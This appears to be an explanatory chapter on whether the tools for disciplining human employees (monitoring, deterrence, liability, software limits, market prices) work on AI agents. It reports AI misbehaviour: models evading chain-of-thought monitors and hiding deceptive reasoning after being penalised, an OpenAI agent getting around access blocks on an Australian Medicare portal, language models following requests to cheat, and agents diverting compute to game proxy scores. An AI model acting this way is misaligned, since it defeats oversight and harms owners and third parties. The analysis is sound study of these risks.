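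OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, which The Stack quotes, reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well monitors can use the model's chain of thought. In its safety overview, OpenAI says Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

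Both findings can be true, and they affect the owner's loss in opposite directions. If a new model does half as much harm each month but the harm goes unnoticed for three times as long, the loss before repair is 50 percent higher. OpenAI's findings don't show whether Astra's detection lag in ordinary use has tripled, or even grown.

The problem could get worse with later models. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying its design, a looped Transformer, and extending it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

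Trying to correct a model can also make it harder to monitor. Kovařík and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI penalised a model for showing deceptive reasoning. The model eventually stopped showing such reasoning but kept the unwanted behaviour. The owner of the hiring firm can't read her manager's thoughts either, so losing this evidence would not by itself make the AI harder to monitor than the manager. But she would depend more on reruns and logs to check the AI, while the manager would still have colleagues who might report him.

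### Expecting an AI to choose as a person would

An owner may also find a fault late because she doesn't expect it. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested how well people predict an AI's choices. In January 2025, they asked 300 Americans to make nine decisions about risk, delayed payments, generosity and strategy, with real money at stake. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 percent of GPT-4o's average choice.

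| Decision | People's own average choice | Their average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to the AI's. On a scale where 0 is the human average and 1 is the AI average, these averages fell between 0.08 and 0.20.

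Participants also expected the AI to resemble them personally. Someone who gave away ten more tokens than average, out of 100, predicted that the AI would give away about 3.5 more. People with more experience of AI did not predict more accurately.

In September 2025, He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict human choices instead. They relied on their own preferences to a similar extent, but their average predictions were much more accurate. For example, they expected people to give away 24 tokens out of 100, and the true average was 20. This suggests that the owner may be able to predict a manager's choices better than an AI system's. The experiment didn't measure how carefully people check an agent's work, but someone who expects an AI to choose as she would has less reason to look for differences.

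He and colleagues show in a model that an owner who underestimates an AI's error can be worse off when the AI improves. Suppose she loses 1 per decision by following a rule of thumb, and would lose more by investigating each case. The AI's choices are off by 2.1, and the loss is the square of the error, or 4.41. She thinks the error is only half as large, so she expects a loss of about 1.10 and keeps her rule. When a better version reduces the error to 1.9, she expects a loss of about 0.90 and delegates, which raises her actual loss from 1 to 3.61.

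He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and had it answer without working through the problem first. Newer systems may make choices closer to what people expect. People's tendency to project their own preferences onto an AI may last longer, because people with different preferences make different predictions about the same AI, so some of them must be wrong.

Before giving a hiring system any authority, the owner could write down whom she expects it to choose in 50 old cases and then run it on them. She could start her inspection with the cases where she guessed wrong.

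## Sanctions, liability and who answers for the decision

An employee who knows that the owner may inspect his work has a reason to behave well before she finds anything wrong. This effect is deterrence. An agent who considers only his own interests holds back when

ps > g,

where g is his gain from the misconduct, p is the chance that someone catches him, and s is what the sanction would cost him. Suppose an employee could make $50,000 by steering a contract to his brother's company. He has a 0.3 chance of getting caught, and losing his job and reputation would cost him $400,000. The expected sanction is $120,000, so he leaves the contract alone. He would go ahead if the chance of getting caught fell below 12.5 percent, or if he stood to gain more than $120,000.

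Deterrence takes little effort from the owner because she seldom has to carry out a threat that works. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites a comparison with bank robbery, which the law prevents by punishing robbers rather than searching everyone who enters a bank. If punishment had no effect on the people coming in, the bank would have to search them all.

Punishment also deters people less when they already expect a severe penalty. Once Nick Leeson had hidden his first large losses at Barings, further bets probably added little to the punishment he could expect.

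### What an AI system stands to gain or lose

The hiring system has a real advantage over the employee: it has no brother and no use for $50,000, so it gains nothing from the misconduct that tempts him or her. But a system with a proxy objective can still gain a higher score at the owner's expense. Fines and dismissal affect its choices only if they would lower that score. If they wouldn't, s is zero for the system, and even certain discovery would not deter it.

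Suppose an agent has ten opportunities for misconduct, all equally harmful to the owner. A human manager's gains from them would range evenly from zero to $150,000. An expected sanction of $120,000 for each act deters him from eight, so he takes two. An aligned AI system takes none, and a system whose objective favours all ten takes them all. On average, the AI therefore does more harm than the manager if it has more than a 20 percent chance of being misaligned in this way.

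If the manager had only a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the expected sanction would be $40,000, and he would take about seven of the ten opportunities. The threshold would then rise to about 73 percent. An owner who supervises people well should therefore demand more of an AI system before replacing those people with it.

Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling an agent will work on AI. The owner could try to restore deterrence by using a system that values having its own money, but this would recreate the conflict of interest she wanted to remove. A system that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Monitoring is difficult when a system works faster than people can follow, and it identifies misconduct without preventing or punishing it. Dismissal, the simplest sanction, may also be expensive if the business depends on the system.

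He also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem, because AI agents tend to fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty. That description fits a customer service system that gives out the wrong refund policy, but not a hiring system that competently selects people who will stay, or the models that identified a target as out of bounds and attacked it anyway. His conclusion doesn't depend on this distinction, since a fine would have changed any of these results only if the system's objective took account of it.

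Liability can also compensate the owner. Under American agency law, a human agent who breaches his duties must pay for the harm he causes his principal, as Cheong, Hua and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. If the manager causes $100,000 of damage and can repay $30,000, the owner loses $70,000. An AI system has no assets, so it can repay nothing. Responsibility may pass to the developers and vendors, who have money and reputations to lose, but Cheong and colleagues warn that it is hard to prove which of them caused the harm.

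### Finding the right agent to punish

Some legal scholars think sanctions could work on AI systems directly. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that a competent system will avoid harmful conduct if the penalty would set back its goal more than the conduct would advance it. This doesn't require the system to be conscious. Almost any long-term goal requires money and computing power, so taking them away could work as a penalty.

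A penalty has to reach the system that caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI system's action to a responsible person, from "thick" identification, which picks out a particular AI agent that lasts over time and has a coherent set of goals.

An imaginary household shows why it can be hard to establish which AI system is responsible for a decision. The household lets an AI assistant improve its slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults systems from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the household's network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can trace the one that approved the change.

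Suppose investigators can narrow the suspects to five systems with separate goals and have to pick one at random to sanction. The expected sanction in the first example then falls from $120,000 to $24,000, which is less than the $50,000 gain. If all five systems pursued the same goal, it would matter much less which of them lost its resources.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and be sued, and the law would treat an action as the company's only if the action carried a secure digital certificate, which would lead back to the human owners. The AI systems in charge would need the company's assets for their own goals, so they would have a reason to avoid incurring damages and to keep control away from systems with different goals.

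The sanction could not exceed what the company owned, so if it had $40,000 and a 0.3 chance of getting caught, the expected sanction would be at most $12,000. The arrangement would also give the AI systems resources to protect, which is the kind of interest Kolt warns against. The arrangement seems more useful for systems that run for months and handle money than for one that ranks a single set of applicants.

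### Limits built into software

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look to software engineering for ways to prevent them, rather than trying to make AI systems respond to penalties. Much of the internet uses a client-server architecture, in which one program, the client, sends requests to another, the server. An application programming interface (API) defines which requests the server accepts. Desai and Riedl call this restraint on an AI agent "arguably stronger" than the law's discipline of a human agent.

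If the bank's server rejects every payment above $10,000, that limit is more dependable than a sanction because it holds whatever the system's objective. The employment agency's refusal to supply more than 80 workers works the same way.

A limit enforced by a server works only for harms that someone can describe in advance. The server can block a large payment, but a job offer to the wrong applicant looks like any other job offer. The server must also have no flaws that let a client bypass the limit.

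### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent found such a flaw in an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked access to some of the information, and the agent found a way around the blocks.

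OpenAI later explained that the model, without an account or password, had sent instructions through the public reporting interface and made the server carry them out. The model read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Most of the dates below come from government emails and messages that a minister released in November and that Information Age summarises in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

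| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that the agency responsible for Medicare keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
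| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| October | OpenAI and Anthropic tell parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches |
| 10 November | The government accepts all 18 recommendations of a rapid review |

OpenAI sent its email twelve weeks after the break-in, having known about it for at least four weeks. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected the break-in and that Albanese said investigators would look into why.

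OpenAI was the principal here, but most of the harm fell on the Australian government, which had not delegated anything to the agent. The direct damage appears to have been minor. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI would probably face no consequences.

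The break-in also shows what can happen when software security has to replace legal deterrence. An old portal with a hidden flaw may stay safe for years if the people able to exploit it fear prosecution. That fear does not protect it from an AI agent whose objective takes no account of prosecution. An organisation that replaces people with AI may therefore need better software security wherever it had relied on the law, and so may other organisations whose systems the AI can reach.

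The Australian government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 to create an AI safety regulator that could impose penalties. It is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI model. Companies can currently decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

A fine on its own could make disclosure less likely. Suppose a company discovers that its agent has broken into a website, and there is a 5 percent chance that anyone else will find out. If the fine is $20 million, keeping quiet has an expected cost of $1 million. A company that considers only money will report the incident only if reporting costs less than that. The review recommended compulsory reporting within a time limit, which would add a penalty for keeping quiet. HeadTopics says that companies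 that report promptly should receive some protection from penalties, which would make reporting cheaper.

### An agent that refuses

A person may also refuse to act dishonestly because he thinks it is wrong, whatever his chance of getting caught. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues compared how often people and language models refuse.

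In one experiment, 390 people acted as principals in a die-rolling task. An agent would report ten die rolls for them, and each report earned them one to six cents, depending on the number reported. A dishonest agent could report a six every time. The principals wrote instructions for a human agent and for an AI agent. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned more if they followed the instructions.

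In a second experiment, the principals earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, and an agent then declared their income for tax. The 35 percent tax they owed went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity.

When principals asked them to cheat as much as possible, human agents obeyed only about 25 to 40 percent of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The language models obeyed about 95 percent of the time in the die-rolling task and about 60 percent in the tax task. The gap in the die-rolling task remained when Köbis and colleagues swapped the instructions meant for humans with those meant for machines, so the difference in instructions doesn't explain it.

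Among the warnings tested, a general reminder about honesty had little effect on most models in the die-rolling task. The most effective warning explicitly banned the particular kind of cheating and came at the end of the principal's own instructions. An owner can write such a warning only if she knows in advance what dishonest managers might ask for.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the rates may differ for current systems. The sums were also small, and the agents had no colleagues or continuing relationship with the principal. Even so, the gap shows that an organisation can lose a safeguard, perhaps one it did not know it had, when it replaces people with AI.

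Suppose a manager wants a clerk to falsify the quarterly figures, which would earn the manager a $20,000 bonus and cost the firm $100,000. The table uses the highest obedience rate for the human agents and the die-rolling rate for the models.

| Who prepares the figures | Chance of obeying | Manager's expected gain | Firm's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 40% | $8,000 | $40,000 |
| AI system | 95% | $19,000 | $95,000 |

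The manager gains $11,000 by replacing the clerk, and the owner loses $55,000. The clerk's refusal protects the firm from the manager, but the manager sees it as an obstacle because he wants an agent who does as he says. The AI system is more reliable from his point of view, and he may describe it that way. The owner should therefore be careful about letting a manager choose which of his subordinates to replace. In a further study by Köbis and colleagues, principals who could choose an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

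A clerk might also refuse a lawful instruction that he dislikes, such as preparing redundancy notices, and an obedient system would then serve the owner better. But the system's obedience harms her most where managers often have something to gain from dishonesty.

A manager may also ask a machine for something he would not do himself. In two earlier experiments, Köbis and colleagues had people report die rolls or pass the job to a simple algorithm. About 95 percent of those who reported for themselves were honest. The share fell to about 75 percent among people who wrote exact rules for the algorithm, and to about 50 percent among those who chose its training data. Among people who only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent chose full accuracy. The dial let them profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. An owner can reduce this temptation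 by requiring managers to give AI systems specific instructions, which also leave a clearer record of who asked for what.

### Can market prices restrain an AI system?

Competition punishes firms that waste resources, so it might also discourage an AI system from wasting them. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies this possibility in a model of a whole economy. Each firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent uses part of it for the firm's work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score. For example, it might use that capacity to pass a performance test without solving the underlying problem. The owner knows the agent's objective but can't control how it divides the capacity.

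The agent chooses b to maximise

mΠ + f(b).

Here Π is the firm's profit, and f(b) is the proxy score, which rises more and more slowly as b grows. The term m is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits every firm at once. The agent diverts capacity until the expected profit lost by diverting a little more equals the gain in its score.

Falling wages limit how much capacity AI agents divert from useful work. When agents divert capacity, employees have less useful AI work to build on, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the next unit of useful AI work more profitable. Since the agent's objective includes profit, it then has more reason to return to useful work.

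Shared risk weakens this restraint. The common disaster becomes more likely as the agents' total diverted capacity rises, and it would destroy part of every firm's income without changing the proxy scores. As the risk grows, m falls, and useful work becomes less attractive relative to diversion.

These two forces can produce two stable outcomes in the same economy. The figures below are invented to fit Pinter's equations for a disaster that destroys half of all output.

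| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity diverted | 10% | 40% |
| Profit from one more unit of useful work, before any disaster | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of disaster | 5% | 80% |
| Share of profit the firm can expect to keep | 97.5% | 60% |
| Expected profit from one more unit of useful work | 9.75 | 7.2 |
| Score from one more unit of diversion | 9.75 | 7.2 |

In both columns, the last two rows are equal, so no agent gains by changing what it does. If the chance of disaster had stayed at 5 percent when diversion reached 40 percent, another unit of useful work would have been worth 11.7, compared with 7.2 from diversion, and the agents would have gone back to work. At 80 percent, heavy diversion makes the disaster likely, which in turn leads the agents to keep diverting. Pinter shows that the model has only one equilibrium if the chance of disaster is fixed.

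An owner can't escape the high-diversion economy alone, because one firm's capacity has almost no effect on the total. For the same reason, firms may install more AI capacity than is good for everyone, although Pinter finds that the opposite can happen in an economy with two sectors. Extra checking doesn't necessarily help. If every firm checks its agents more, useful AI work increases and wages rise, which makes that work less profitable and partly cancels the improvement. Moving some spending from AI capacity to checking can still leave people better off.

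Prices restrain a hiring system only if its objective includes the firm's profit, and a real system's objective may not. If the system's score doesn't depend on profit, a change in wages will affect its choices no more than a fine would.

Pinter had no measurements of how much capacity real agents divert, so he asked frontier language models for plausible values. Their central estimates gave a single equilibrium with fairly low diversion, while their more pessimistic scenarios allowed much larger losses. Pinter describes the exercise as exploratory, and an owner should give it little weight because the estimates came from AI models rather than from observing agents at work.
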